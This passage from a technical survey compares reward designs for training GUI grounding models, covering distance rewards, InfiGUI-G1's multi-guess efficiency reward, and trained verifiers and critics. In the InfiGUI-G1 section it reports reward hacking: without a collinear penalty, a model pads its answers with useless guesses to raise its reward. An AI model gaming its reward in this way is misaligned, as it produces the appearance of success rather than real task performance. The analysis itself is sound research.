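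### Exponential decay in FDC-Ground

Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FDC-Ground*, use a reward that falls faster with distance than SE-GUI's:

$$R = \left(1 - \frac{D}{D_{\max}}\right)e^{-0.004D} + \begin{cases} 0.5 & \text{inside the box} \\ 0 & \text{outside the box} \end{cases}$$

D is the distance in pixels to the center, and D_max is the length of the screen's diagonal. After one pass over 3,200 training examples, the 7-billion-parameter model scores 91.0% on ScreenSpot-v2.

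Zeng and colleagues criticize SE-GUI's formula for depending on screen resolution. A click 300 pixels from the target scores 0.49 if the maximum distance is 1,000 pixels and 0.81 if it is 3,000. Under their own reward, the score changes only from 0.21 to 0.27. The dependence on resolution matters less than it appears to, because GRPO only compares clicks on the same screenshot.

They do identify a more serious problem, that many misses receive positive advantages. Their formula makes this worse because the bonus for a hit is only 0.5. On a 1,920 × 1,080 screen with an 800 × 40 pixel search bar, a hit 390 pixels from the bar's center scores 0.67. A click five pixels above the bar's top edge, halfway along its length, misses but scores 0.89.

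FDC-Ground therefore prunes each group before updating the policy. If a group contains both hits and misses, it keeps only hits with positive advantages and misses with negative ones, then uses up to four of these with the largest advantages. In such groups, the distance term can no longer reward a miss or penalize a hit, and affects only which answers remain and how strongly they count. The distance term still ranks the answers in groups that are all hits or all misses.

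The method also keeps sampling until it finds a hit or reaches a limit, but this doesn't work for every prompt. The untrained 7-billion-parameter model missed the target in all 32 attempts on about 22% of prompts. Zeng and colleagues report that pruning improved accuracy by 5.9% over standard GRPO and made training 1.18 times as fast.

A low baseline inflates some of the other reported gains. The paper reports a 38.6-point improvement on ScreenSpot-v2 for the 3-billion-parameter model, from 46.9% to 85.5%. But *UI-AGILE* measured 80.7% for the same untrained model, which would make the gain about five points.

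### Grading only the hits

UI-AGILE gives no credit for misses. Its reward grades hits by how central they are:

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 + e^{-C d^2} & \text{inside the box} \\ 0 & \text{outside the box} \end{cases}, \qquad d = \max\left(\frac{|\Delta x|}{w/2},\ \frac{|\Delta y|}{h/2}\right)$$

Here Δx and Δy are the click's offsets from the center, w and h are the box's width and height, and C is a constant chosen by grid search. The distance d is 0 at the center and 1 anywhere on the edge, so points with equal reward form rectangles with the same proportions as the box.

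Groups in which every sample misses the target still produce no signal under this reward. UI-AGILE handles them by cropping the screenshot around the target at a random offset and sampling again, up to four attempts in total. In the first pass through the data, between 19% and 38% of items needed this resampling.

*UI-AGILE* reports that the graded reward improved its 3-billion-parameter model by 10% on ScreenSpot-Pro and cropping improved it by 12.4%. These are probably relative gains, like the paper's headline figure. If so, the graded reward accounts for about 3.4 points of the full model's 37.9% score. The 7-billion-parameter version scores 44.0% on ScreenSpot-Pro and 92.1% on ScreenSpot-v2 after two passes through 9,000 examples.

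Lei, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *GUI-Spotlight*, tested nearly the same idea and got the opposite result. Their model uses tools to crop the screenshot over several turns before it clicks. They compared the box rule with a reward that uses the same distance d:

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 + b\,(1-d)^{\gamma} & \text{inside the box} \\ 0 & \text{outside the box} \end{cases}$$

The constant b sets the largest bonus and γ controls how sharply it peaks. After 400 training steps, accuracy on ScreenSpot-Pro was slightly lower with the graded reward.

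This is a narrow test of dense rewards. Misses scored 0 under both versions, so the test can't show whether credit for near misses helps. The score for the final click also has a weight of only 0.3 in GUI-Spotlight's main reward. A quarter of that reward comes from the IoU between each crop and the target's box, which already gives the model graded feedback about location.

### GTA1 and the plain box rule

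*GTA1* (Savarese, Xiong and Li, 2025) argues that a model needs only the box rule. The paper compares that rule with versions that also reward written reasoning (the format reward) or the IoU of a predicted box.

| Reward | ScreenSpot-Pro (%) | ScreenSpot-v2 (%) | OSWorld-G (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box rule | 50.1 | 92.4 | 67.7 |
| Box rule and format | 46.9 | 93.2 | 67.0 |
| Box rule and IoU | 42.2 | 89.2 | 59.2 |
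| All three | 44.5 | 89.3 | 59.9 |

The IoU reward lowered the ScreenSpot-Pro score by 7.9 points, far more than the difference between most rewards in this field. But IoU is a poor substitute for a distance reward, because it is zero for any box that doesn't touch the target, however close the box is. It also requires the model to output a whole box. Savarese and colleagues did not test a distance reward, so we can't conclude from their experiment that one would be useless.

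GTA1-7B shows that a model can do well without a distance-based reward. It scores 50.1% on ScreenSpot-Pro, higher than SE-GUI and GUI-G². It may have used far more data than they did, though the count is unclear. Lei and colleagues put it at 1.56 million samples, while the GTA1 dataset that Ramasubramanian and colleagues used has 70,528.

### Why the results conflict

The studies differ in what they reward and in the model they start from.

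| Study | Starting model | Credit for near misses | Result on ScreenSpot-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| SE-GUI | Qwen2.5-VL, a general model | yes | 4.2 points above binary |
| UI-AGILE | Qwen2.5-VL, a general model | no | about 3.4 points above binary |
| GUI-Spotlight | UI-TARS-1.5, trained for GUI tasks | no | slightly below binary |
| GTA1 | UI-TARS and OpenCUA, trained for GUI tasks | not tested | 50.1% with the box rule alone |

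Credit for near misses explains part of the pattern. It distinguishes SE-GUI's reward from GUI-Spotlight's, and in GUI-G²'s ablation, most of the benefit came from rewarding predictions outside the target box. But it can't explain UI-AGILE's gain of several points, because UI-AGILE varied the reward by distance only for predictions that hit the target.

UI-AGILE and GUI-Spotlight use almost the same formula, so the starting model is a more likely explanation for their conflicting results. UI-AGILE's ablation used a general model with 3 billion parameters. GUI-Spotlight started from a 7-billion-parameter model that was already trained to click, and it could zoom in before answering. Such a model probably has less to gain from being pushed toward the center. The graded reward can even add noise, because if all eight clicks hit the target, the ones nearest the edge get negative advantages although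 they are correct. MAI-UI, whose dense rewards performed about as well as the box rule, also trained models specialized for GUI tasks.

The amount of data may matter too. SE-GUI used only 3,018 examples, so there was good reason to extract a signal even from groups without a hit. This is less necessary in a project with many more examples, where some can go unused.

The studies also differ in their training algorithms. GUI-Spotlight used a modified relative of GRPO and added a loss that trains the policy to imitate its own correct answers. Ramasubramanian and colleagues kept SE-GUI's reward and changed only how training converts scores into advantages. Giving more weight to rare high scores barely changed single-answer accuracy compared with RLOO, another relative of GRPO. But the resulting 7-billion-parameter model was as likely to hit the target at least once in four attempts as the RLOO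 model was in 1,024. The researchers ran one seed per method, but a difference this large suggests that how useful a dense reward is depends partly on the training algorithm.

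## InfiGUI-G1's reward for a set of guesses

A reward that scores one click per rollout can only reinforce clicks the policy already makes. If the policy strongly favors the wrong button for an instruction, it may never click the right one. To address this, InfiGUI-G1, a pair of models from 2025, lists several points in one answer, and the reward scores the whole list. It is the survey's other main example of a learned reward.

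### Wrong aim and wrong element

*InfiGUI-G1* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of error. In a spatial error, the model chooses the right element but clicks outside it. For example, a click meant for the calendar's Week button lands three pixels past its edge. In a semantic error, the model clicks accurately on the wrong element. The paper's example is the instruction "Use the camera to search for an object" on a screen with icons for both Camera and Google Lens. Google Lens is correct because it searches by image, but a model that doesn't understand the icons well clicks Camera.

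Suppose all eight rollouts click Camera. The box rule gives each of them 0, so the group provides no signal. A distance reward gives them different scores, but only according to where on the Camera icon they land. Clicks on the side nearer Google Lens score higher, and which side that is depends on the screen's layout. The policy could in principle drift to Google Lens, but until a click lands there, no score links that icon to the instruction. Liu and colleagues call this a "confidence trap".

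Zhang and colleagues tested ten models on five datasets and found that about 74 to 88% of wrong clicks hit another element instead of the background. Random clicks would typically do so 23 to 39% of the time. Dense rewards don't remove the problem. On ScreenSpot-Pro, their figures imply that 64% of GUI-G²'s misses and 70% of SE-GUI's hit another element.

Not all wrong-element clicks are semantic errors, since a badly aimed click can also land on a neighboring button. Zhang and colleagues found that most wrong-element clicks fell outside a rectangle three times as wide and tall as the target. But for a 10-pixel icon, the edges of that rectangle are only 15 pixels from the center, so some of these clicks may still be due to bad aim. Mistakes that models share are better evidence of misunderstanding. In 55 to 79% of the items that at least two models missed, several models chose the same wrong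 element.

Other researchers attribute more of the failures to poor aim. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measure Twice, Click Once*, argue that models usually understand the instruction but struggle to locate the target precisely. Their evidence is that models hit the target much more often when given several attempts, but that would also happen if a model could not determine which of two icons was the right one. *GUI-Perturbed* (2026) reports that spatial failures were the most common kind in a manual analysis, but its spatial category includes misreading words such as "above" and "left", which Liu and colleagues would probably count as semantic.

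### Several candidates in one answer

Liu and colleagues call their method Adaptive Exploration Policy Optimization (AEPO). It processes each training example in five steps.

1. The policy reads the screenshot and instruction, writes out its reasoning and lists N candidate points. It chooses N itself.
2. A format check gives the answer 1 if it has the right structure. Otherwise the total reward is 0.
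3. If the candidates lie on a line, the accuracy reward is −1, even if one of them is correct.
4. Otherwise, the method goes through the list in order and finds the rank k of the first candidate inside the annotated box. The accuracy reward depends on N and k.
5. The training algorithm compares eight such answers and makes the better ones more likely.

The accuracy reward is an efficiency, defined as utility divided by cost:

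$$\eta = \frac{U}{C}$$

The utility U is 1 if any candidate hits the box and −1 if none does. The cost C is the geometric mean of two quantities, the number of candidates proposed and the number checked before the search ends. A successful search ends at rank k, so the cost is √(N·k). An unsuccessful one checks all N candidates, so the cost is √(N·N) = N. This gives

$$R_{\text{accuracy}} = \begin{cases} \dfrac{1}{\sqrt{N k}} & \text{if a candidate hits the box} \\[2ex] -\dfrac{1}{N} & \text{if none does} \end{cases}$$

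With a single candidate, the reward is 1 for a hit and −1 for a miss, which is the box rule on a different scale. The table shows the reward for several answers to the camera instruction, assuming the icons are not in a line.

| Candidates, in order | N | k | Accuracy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Lens | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Camera, Google Lens | 2 | 2 | 1/√4 = 0.50 |
| Camera, Photos, Google Lens, Search | 4 | 3 | 1/√12 ≈ 0.29 |
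| Camera | 1 | – | −1 |
| Camera, Photos | 2 | – | −0.50 |

Liu and colleagues train with RLOO (REINFORCE Leave-One-Out), which subtracts the average reward of the other rollouts in the group:

$$A_i = R_i - \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \ne i} R_j$$

Unlike GRPO, RLOO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so the absolute differences between rewards matter.

Suppose seven rollouts answer only "Camera" and one answers "Camera, Google Lens". The longer answer gets an advantage of 0.5 − (−1) = 1.5, and each of the others gets about −0.21. All eight start with Camera, so the updates to that first point roughly cancel out, and the model becomes more likely to continue the list with Google Lens. A later rollout that puts Google Lens, the correct icon, first and Camera second scores 0.71, and Google Lens alone scores 1, so the correct icon can then move to the front of the list.

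### Why the method needs a penalty

The formula can also reward useless guesses. Suppose the first candidate is correct with probability p and the policy adds N − 1 candidates that always miss. The expected accuracy reward is

$$\frac{p}{\sqrt N} - \frac{1-p}{N}$$

At p = 0.5, the expected reward is 0 for one candidate, 0.10 for two and 0.125 for four. When p is below about 63%, adding a second guess that has no chance of being right raises the expected reward, because a longer list reduces the penalty for failure more than the reward for success. The gain is larger when the policy is less certain.

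Longer lists of guesses score higher even when every list misses the target. For example, if seven rollouts answer "Camera" and one answers "Camera, Photos", the longer answer gets an advantage of +0.5. This provides a signal where the box rule would give none, but it only favors making more guesses and doesn't indicate which icon is correct.

The collinear penalty is meant to stop the policy from scanning across the screen in a straight line. The published paper applies it if three points form a triangle with zero area, while the extended version (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applies it if the area is close to zero. The penalty can't apply to lists of one or two points, so it also makes longer lists riskier.

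The penalty can also apply to sensible answers, because interfaces often arrange elements in rows and columns. A policy that can't determine which calendar view the user wants might list the centers of the Day, Week and Month buttons. These lie on a horizontal line, so the answer scores −1 even though one candidate is correct. Moving the last point down by one pixel creates a triangle of 25 square pixels, which would pass the zero-area test but might fail the looser one.

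Wang and colleagues use a graded alternative in their later method, which also generates several candidates in one pass. From the covariance matrix Σ of the points, they calculate a coverage reward:

$$R_{\text{cov}} = \tanh\left(\sqrt{|\det \Sigma| + \epsilon}\right)$$

The determinant is zero when the points lie on a line and grows as they spread out in two dimensions, so the policy gets more reward for spreading its guesses instead of losing all of it when they line up.

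### Results when only the first guess counts

Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on about 44,000 examples from public datasets. Training made three passes over the data on 16 H800 GPUs, with up to about 1.06 million rollouts in total. Each example needs one annotated box, as with the box rule.

For comparison, they trained the same models on the same data to give a single answer, with a plain hit-or-miss reward. The table gives accuracy in percent, counting only the first candidate from InfiGUI-G1. MMBench-GUI covers six platforms, UI-Vision covers desktop programs, and UI-I2E-Bench contains many instructions that don't name their target directly.

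| Benchmark | 3B, single answer | 3B, InfiGUI-G1 | 7B, single answer | 7B, InfiGUI-G1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScreenSpot-v2 | 90.1 | 91.1 | 92.5 | 93.5 |
| ScreenSpot-Pro | 39.8 | 45.2 | 47.6 | 51.9 |
| MMBench-GUI | 70.9 | 73.4 | 79.3 | 80.8 |
| UI-Vision | 19.4 | 22.0 | 24.1 | 26.1 |
| UI-I2E-Bench | 71.6 | 72.6 | 75.8 | 77.4 |

The paper's headline gain of "up to 9.0%" is relative and matches the 7B model's 4.3-point improvement on ScreenSpot-Pro. The 3B model improved more on the same benchmark, by 5.4 points (13.6%).

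The gain therefore persists when the test scores only the first point in the model's list. The model card for InfiX-ai's *InfiGUI-G1-7B* also gives an example prompt that asks for a list of points. Later entries can't change the first point, but the model may compare several elements in its reasoning before it writes the list, so a prompt that allows only one point might give different results.

The 7B model's score on ScreenSpot-Pro rises to 58.0% if a response counts as correct when any of its candidates is correct, with an average of two candidates per response. An agent can't use that extra accuracy unless it has a way to choose the correct candidate to click.

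The improvements on the three benchmarks in the published paper are statistically significant (p < 0.001). The test compares finished models, so it doesn't account for differences between training runs. The paper also reports standard deviations over five runs. On ScreenSpot-v2 they are 0.05 and 0.09 points, or about one click, so the runs were probably repeated tests of the same trained model. The one-point gains on that benchmark could still be due to the training seed, but the larger gains on ScreenSpot-Pro are more convincing.

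The 7B single-answer baseline scores 47.6% on ScreenSpot-Pro, matching GUI-G² and SE-GUI. The three projects used different data and prompts, but this is further evidence that a well-trained box-rule model can do as well as one with a dense reward.

### Whether it reduced semantic errors

UI-I2E-Bench provides the clearest support for the semantic explanation. The 7B model improved from 70.2% to 72.7% on implicit instructions, which require some inference, but only from 84.8% to 85.0% on explicit ones. The 3B model gained 1.7 points on implicit instructions and lost 0.2 on explicit ones.

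Results for icons are less consistent. Liu and colleagues report that InfiGUI-G1 improved more on icons than on text in ScreenSpot-Pro, which would make sense because icons require the model to know what a symbol means. Averaged over the six software categories, the 7B model gained 6.3 points on icons and 3.2 on text. The 3B model gained 3.3 points on icons and 6.4 on text, so the claim holds for that model only in relative terms.

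The InfiGUI-G1 paper tests for the confidence trap directly by giving the single-answer models several independent attempts. On ScreenSpot-Pro, the 7B model hit the target at least once in four attempts on 52.1% of items, compared with 47.6% in the standard test, so its attempts evidently repeated the same mistakes. InfiGUI-G1 reached 58.0% with about two candidates, which suggests that listing alternatives in one answer produces more varied guesses than sampling again.

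The paper also reports results on hard items, which the untrained model had missed in all 16 attempts. On these, the 7B model's accuracy rose from 10.8% with single answers to 17.4% with AEPO, a relative gain of 61%, compared with 8% on items of medium difficulty. In percentage points the gains are much closer, at 6.6 and 5.8, so AEPO's benefit wasn't mainly on hard items.

### Separating the guesses from the reward

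Removing one part at a time shows how much the results depend on the reward formula. The table gives ScreenSpot-Pro scores, with the 3B model before the slash and the 7B model after it.

| Version | First guess correct (%) | Any guess correct (%) | Average number of guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 45.2 / 51.9 | 52.0 / 58.0 | 2.1 / 2.0 |
| Single answer | 39.8 / 47.6 | – | 1 / 1 |
| Several guesses, plain reward | 38.4 / 41.4 | 42.1 / 45.5 | 1.9 / 1.9 |
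| No rank k in the formula | 38.1 / 44.0 | 47.6 / 50.5 | 2.5 / 1.9 |
| No collinear penalty | 35.3 / 37.0 | 44.1 / 43.8 | 6.6 / 8.2 |

With a plain reward for several guesses, the 7B model hit the target with at least one guess in only 45.5% of items, less often than the single-answer model did with its one guess. The gain therefore depends on combining multiple guesses with the efficiency formula.

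Without the rank k, a correct fourth guess would earn the same reward as a correct first guess. The 7B model trained without k included the target among its guesses in 50.5% of items but put it first in only 44.0%.

Without the collinear penalty, the 7B model averaged more than eight guesses but found the target less often than the single-answer model. Liu and colleagues call this reward hacking, and the calculation above predicts it for a policy that can pad its list of guesses without penalty.

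The extended version gives different results for the single-answer models in this comparison, 40.4% and 46.5%. With these figures, the 7B model gains 5.4 points instead of 4.3, so the size of the effect is uncertain by about a point.

### Other ways to reach the right element

*GroundGUI* (Xie, Tian and colleagues, 2026) keeps single answers and the box rule but adds a stage before reinforcement learning. In this stage, a frozen copy of the model acts as a teacher and receives the screenshot with the target highlighted. The student receives the ordinary screenshot and learns to match the teacher's token probabilities along the student's own answers. This gives the student a training signal even when every click would miss.

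With an 8-billion-parameter model and 12,000 examples, reinforcement learning alone raised the average over five benchmarks from 68.0% to 68.9%, and running the teacher stage before it raised the average to 69.9%. On ScreenSpot-Pro, the teacher stage added only half a point (63.4% to 63.9%). The final 63.9% is 12 points above InfiGUI-G1-7B's score, but most of that lead came from a newer base model and supervised training, which had already reached 62.4%.

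Zhang and colleagues instead train the model to prefer the target over a specific wrong element. They collected 4,292 pairs of target and wrong element from the mistakes of two other models and added an equal number of ordinary examples. Accuracy on ScreenSpot-Pro rose from 54.7% to 66.0%, but clicks on wrong elements fell only from 33.8% to 30.3% of all predictions. Most of the improvement came from fewer clicks on the background, even though the method was designed to reduce clicks on wrong elements.

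### A formula over a set

InfiGUI-G1's reward is rule-based, although Hu and colleagues describe it as a learned reward that "goes further" than GUI-G² because it scores the full set of candidates instead of a single prediction. Scoring a set changes the input to the reward but doesn't make the reward learned. N and k come from the policy's answer, and the box comes from the annotation. The values 1 and −1 are fixed, and the square root follows from the choice of a geometric mean. Liu and colleagues fitted none of these to data, and the formula doesn't change during training.

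The formula has less to adjust than GUI-G²'s, which has the constant α. It also uses less of the screen's geometry, since distance to the target has no effect and the element's size affects only whether a point falls inside the box. It is therefore a poor example of the survey's argument that learned rewards work well for grounding because they exploit geometry.

Hu and colleagues also link the method to GRPO through its "group-relative structure". That structure comes from RLOO, which compares eight separate answers for both this method and the single-answer baseline. The reward itself depends only on the candidates within one answer.

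The policy adapts how many candidates it lists, while the formula that scores them stays the same. The trained 7B model lists an average of 1.4 candidates on ScreenSpot-v2 and 2.1 on the much harder UI-Vision.

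## Verifiers and critics trained to judge clicks

GUI-G² and InfiGUI-G1 both compute click rewards with a formula, so neither shows whether a model trained on examples could judge clicks better. Some of these trained models are verifiers, which predict whether one marked location fulfils the instruction. Others are critics, a looser term for models that score or rank actions.

A trained verifier or critic can reward the policy during training, or it can choose among the policy's guesses when the finished agent runs. Choosing among guesses doesn't change the policy and adds computation to every click, whereas rewarding the policy adds none after training ends. The two main examples for grounding, GUI-Actor and the method in *Measure Twice, Click Once*, use their trained judges only to choose among guesses.

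### GUI-Actor's verifier

The model in *GUI-Actor* divides the screenshot into patches of 28 × 28 pixels and spreads its attention over them instead of writing coordinates, so a single pass produces a list of places to click. A separate verifier then picks one.

The verifier is a 2-billion-parameter model that the developers fine-tuned from UI-TARS-2B, a small GUI model. Its input is the instruction and a screenshot with a hollow red circle at one point, and its output is "True" or "False". The training examples come from the labeled screens of OS-Atlas. For each instruction, the developers made one positive and one negative example:

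- In the positive example, the circle is at the center of the annotated box.
- In the negative example, the circle is at the center of another element's box on the same screen, or at a random point outside the target.

This gave 730,000 examples from about 365,000 instructions with boxes, more than three times as many as GUI-G² used to train its policy. The loss is ordinary cross-entropy, where I is the marked screenshot, x the instruction and y the correct answer:

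$$\mathcal{L} = -\log P(y \mid I, x)$$

If the verifier gives the correct answer a probability of 0.9, the loss is 0.11. At a probability of 0.1 it is 2.30. After training, the score of a marked point is the share of probability that goes to "True":

$$s = \frac{P(\text{True})}{P(\text{True}) + P(\text{False})}$$

The choice of negatives determines what the verifier can learn. The center of the calendar's Month button is a natural negative for "switch to weekly view", but it trains the verifier to tell the two buttons apart, with almost no training in telling x = 1,250 from x = 1,253. Random negatives will rarely land just outside the Week button either. If the button is 50 × 30 pixels, a three-pixel border around it covers about one four-thousandth of a 1,920 × 1,080 screen.

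Some negative examples are also mislabeled. *GUI-Actor* shows a page where both an icon and a text link open the shopping cart, but the annotation covers only the icon. If the link has its own box, the method can label the center of that box "False". The verifier then learns the same mistake the box rule makes with duplicate links.

### What the verifier adds

At run time, the system goes through four steps:

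1. It takes up to 20 patches with the most attention and drops those with less than a fifth of the highest value.
2. It adds points between neighboring patches, because a small icon can straddle the border.
3. It crops a square of 1,000 pixels around each candidate, draws the circle and runs the verifier.
4. It clicks the first candidate whose score passes a threshold, or the highest-scoring one if none does.

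The developers set a different threshold for each benchmark, 0.95 on ScreenSpot-Pro and 0.8 on ScreenSpot-v2. The table shows accuracy in percent for models based on Qwen2-VL. In the light versions, the developers trained only the attention parts they added to the base model.

| Model | ScreenSpot-Pro, alone | ScreenSpot-Pro, with verifier | ScreenSpot-v2, alone | ScreenSpot-v2, with verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
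| GUI-Actor-2B | 36.7 | 41.8 | 88.6 | 89.3 |
| GUI-Actor-7B | 40.7 | 44.2 | 89.5 | 90.9 |
| GUI-Actor-2B, light | 25.4 | 34.0 | 73.9 | 82.3 |
| GUI-Actor-7B, light | 22.9 | 35.8 | 74.9 | 83.8 |

The verifier helps weak models most. With the newer Qwen2.5-VL as the base, it raised accuracy on ScreenSpot-Pro by 3.7 points for the 3-billion-parameter model and 3.1 points for the 7-billion one. But in scientific software, it lowered the 7-billion model's accuracy from 50.8% to 47.2%.

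Most of the improvement was on text. For the Qwen2-VL version of GUI-Actor-7B, accuracy on text targets rose from 55.8% to 60.7%, but accuracy on icons rose only from 16.4% to 17.6%. The verifier is a small GUI model too, and it may be no better at interpreting an unfamiliar icon than the model it checks.

None of this involves a reward. GUI-Actor learned by supervised fine-tuning, and the verifier never scored a rollout.

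### A proposer and a critic in one model

Random negatives have another weakness. Wang and colleagues found that general vision-language models easily reject random points but struggle to reject a grounding model's own wrong guesses, which tend to lie near the target or on another plausible element. Their method, CoPC, trains a critic on exactly those guesses. One model plays both roles:

1. As the proposer, it reads the screenshot and instruction and lists five candidate points.
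2. Software draws the points on the screenshot as numbered markers.
3. As the critic, the same model looks at the marked screenshot and ranks the points.
4. The agent clicks the point that the critic ranked first.

Both roles are trained with GRPO. Every reward except the one for coverage is based on a score s for each point. This score follows GUI-G²'s Gaussian point term, but sets σ to half the box's width both horizontally and vertically.

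The proposer's accuracy reward combines the scores of its K points and adds a bonus r for each point inside the box:

$$R_{\text{acc}} = \sum_{i=1}^{K} \text{softmax}(s_i)\, s_i + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} r_i$$

The softmax gives better points more weight. Wang and colleagues argue that this lets the proposer try varied locations as long as one is right. But the scores only range from 0 to 1, so the weights stay fairly even. One perfect point and four that score 0 earn 0.40 from the first term, compared with 1 for five perfect points. The hit bonus also favors putting all five points on the target.

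The incentive to spread the points out must come from the coverage reward, the hyperbolic tangent that rises with their scatter. The strength of that incentive depends on the coordinate units. The paper's example answer uses whole-number coordinates of up to several hundred. On that scale, a scatter of two units in each direction already scores 0.999 out of 1, so five clicks on the same button could receive nearly the full reward. Coverage would then do little more than discourage points that coincide or lie on a line.

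The critic receives two rewards. The top-choice reward is the score s of the point it ranked first. The ranking reward, known as NDCG (normalized discounted cumulative gain), compares its order with the best possible one:

$$R_{\text{rank}} = \frac{\sum_i s_{\pi_i}/\log_2(i+1)}{\sum_i s_{(i)}/\log_2(i+1)}$$

Here π_i is the point the critic ranked i-th, and s_(i) is the i-th highest score. Suppose the candidates are the centers of the Day, Week and Month buttons, each 50 pixels wide. Week scores 1 and its neighbors score 0.14. The ranking reward is 1 if the critic puts Week first, 0.72 if second and 0.63 if third. The top-choice reward is stricter, at 1 if Week is first and 0.14 otherwise.

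### The order of training

CoPC has no separate stages. Instead, the weight of the coverage and ranking rewards changes during training:

$$R_{\text{proposer}} = R_{\text{acc}} + C_{\text{critic}}\,R_{\text{cov}}, \qquad R_{\text{critic}} = R_{\text{top}} + C_{\text{proposer}}\,R_{\text{rank}}$$

Wang and colleagues call the two weights maturity. C_critic is a running average of the critic's ranking reward, and C_proposer is a running average of the proposer's accuracy reward. Each update moves both averages 1% of the way toward their latest values. The weights are meant to make the proposer learn to find the target first, and spread its guesses only once the critic can rank them.

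The ranking reward is a poor measure of the critic's skill, though. If one of five points is perfect and the others are worthless, a critic that ranks them at random still receives an average reward of 0.59, so the coverage weight can exceed half its maximum.

The annotated box supplies all the labels, since it determines s and, through s, which ranking counts as good. The critic learns alongside the policy, as the survey's definition of a learned reward requires, but it never scores the proposer's clicks. It affects the proposer's reward only through the single number C_critic, which does not indicate which click is better. CoPC therefore uses geometric rewards to train a better way of choosing clicks at run time.

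### What joint training achieved

The closest comparison uses Qwen3-VL-4B. Wang and colleagues also used plain GRPO, with only basic accuracy rewards, to train it to propose and rank points. The table gives the percentage of items where at least one of the five points hit the target, and the percentage where the critic's first choice did.

| Benchmark | GRPO, any point | GRPO, first choice | CoPC, any point | CoPC, first choice |
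|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScreenSpot-Pro | 58.4 | 53.4 | 59.8 | 56.4 |
| ScreenSpot-v2 | 93.1 | 92.5 | 93.1 | 92.6 |
| OSWorld-G | 61.2 | 57.3 | 63.2 | 59.4 |
| MMBench-GUI | 82.9 | 75.7 | 84.5 | 79.3 |
| UI-I2E-Bench | 78.4 | 72.6 | 80.6 | 76.0 |
| UI-Vision, basic | 32.9 | 25.0 | 36.8 | 30.5 |

On ScreenSpot-Pro, the extra rewards and changing weights added 3.0 points. About half of the gain came from better candidates and half from better choices among them. The two runs also differed in training length, as the paper lists about one pass over the data for the GRPO baseline and two for CoPC.

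Most of the improvement over the untrained model came from reinforcement learning itself. Before training, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 46.4% on ScreenSpot-Pro when it answered directly, but 29.3% when it had to propose candidate answers and then rank them. Plain GRPO raised the two-step score to 53.4%. The paper's GRPO baseline uses both steps, so it doesn't show how well a single-answer model would do after the same training.

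The headline gain of "up to 17.2%" is relative and comes from Qwen3-VL-8B, which rose from 50.1% to 58.7% on ScreenSpot-Pro. The same model fell from 80.1% to 78.4% on MMBench-GUI, and UI-TARS-1.5-7B lost 1.4 points on ScreenSpot-v2.

The ablation also uses Qwen3-VL-4B, but its full-method scores don't match those for any benchmark in the main comparison, so only the differences between its rows are informative.

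| Version | Any point correct (%) | First choice correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 70.0 | 67.3 |
| Fixed weights | 62.6 | 57.5 |
| No coverage reward | 66.7 | 63.2 |
| No ranking reward | 69.3 | 64.9 |

Removing the ranking reward hardly changed the candidates but made the choice among them worse, as expected. Using fixed weights was worse than having no coverage reward at all, which fits the argument that early pressure to spread does harm. But the changing weight should reach a substantial value fairly early, so a loss of almost ten points seems surprisingly large unless the fixed weights were badly chosen.

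The two-step method takes longer than giving a single answer. Wang and colleagues also note that the numbered markers can cover part of a tiny element on dense screens, where a critic would be most useful.

### Why grounding still trains on boxes

No published grounding model appears to get its training reward from a trained verifier. If so, the survey's claim that learned rewards have helped grounding most is supported only by rewards computed from formulas.

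This is probably because grounding doesn't need a trained verifier. *GUI-Libra* describes grounding as a "near-ideal" case for direct checking, because each example usually refers to one element with a known box. Zhao and colleagues also list a precise, checkable reward as one of the task's advantages, and *BiGrounder*, from November 2026, still uses the box rule for point answers. On a screen with a correct box, a verifier can at best reproduce the box rule's answer, and it needs a model call for every rollout. It could offer something new on screens without boxes, or where a click outside the box also works.

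The nearest case is *GUI-Shepherd* (Chen, Ji et al., 2025), which trained a model to judge single actions, such as taps, scrolls and typed text, in multi-step phone tasks and used its judgments as a reward. Human annotators marked 52,000 actions as right or wrong, and GPT-4o wrote explanations for the labels. The team fine-tuned UI-TARS-1.5-7B on this data.

In a check of 100 human labels and 100 GPT-4o labels, 98% of the human labels were correct, compared with 92% of GPT-4o's, even with an improved prompt. The model trained on human labels judged new actions with 94.9% accuracy, compared with 89.7% for the model trained on GPT-4o's labels.

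On recorded phone tasks from AndroidControl, GRPO with this reward raised the share of fully correct actions from 62.3% to 64.5%. Better grounding may account for some of the gain, because a tap counts as fully correct only if it lands in the right place. Chen and colleagues did not train a version with a rule-based reward on the same tasks, so it is unclear from this experiment whether the trained reward was better than a rule.

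On live tasks in AndroidWorld, the trained reward raised success from 32.8% to 40.5%, while a reward given only at the end of each task reached 37.0%. The benchmark has 116 tasks, so the difference between the two rewards is about four tasks. Half of the reward model's training examples came from AndroidWorld, so the result is weak evidence that the trained reward would help in unfamiliar apps.

The same judge model can also choose among candidate actions at run time. With three candidates per step, it raised the share of actions of the right type from 77.4% to 81.1%. However, letting the policy choose by its own probabilities reached 80.8%, so the judge added only 0.3 points.

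### Critics for single steps and whole tasks

Wang, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *GAIA* that negative examples generated by rule, such as random click locations, don't resemble an agent's real errors. They instead ran two UI-TARS models on recorded phone tasks and labeled each proposed action by comparing it with the recorded one, which produced 270,000 examples without new human annotation. In a second round, a critic trained on these examples helped choose the actions, bringing the total to about 352,000.

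Their labels are much too coarse for grounding, because a click counts as correct if it is within 14% of the screen distance from the recorded click. Across a screen 1,080 pixels wide, that is about 150 pixels, enough to cover several neighboring buttons. A click on the Month button would usually count as a correct click on Week.

GAIA's critic chooses among eight candidate actions at run time. On ScreenSpot-v2, which was not in its training data, the second-round critic raised UI-TARS-1.5's accuracy from 90.8% to 91.0%, while the first-round critic lowered it to 90.2%. Qwen2.5-VL improved from 65.0% to 71.1%, but other papers report 88.8% for that model without a critic. The gain was much larger on the multi-step phone tasks in GUI-Odyssey, where UI-TARS-1.5 went from 32.9% of steps correct to 50.2%. Generating and scoring eight actions took 3.3 seconds per step, versus 1.5 seconds for one.

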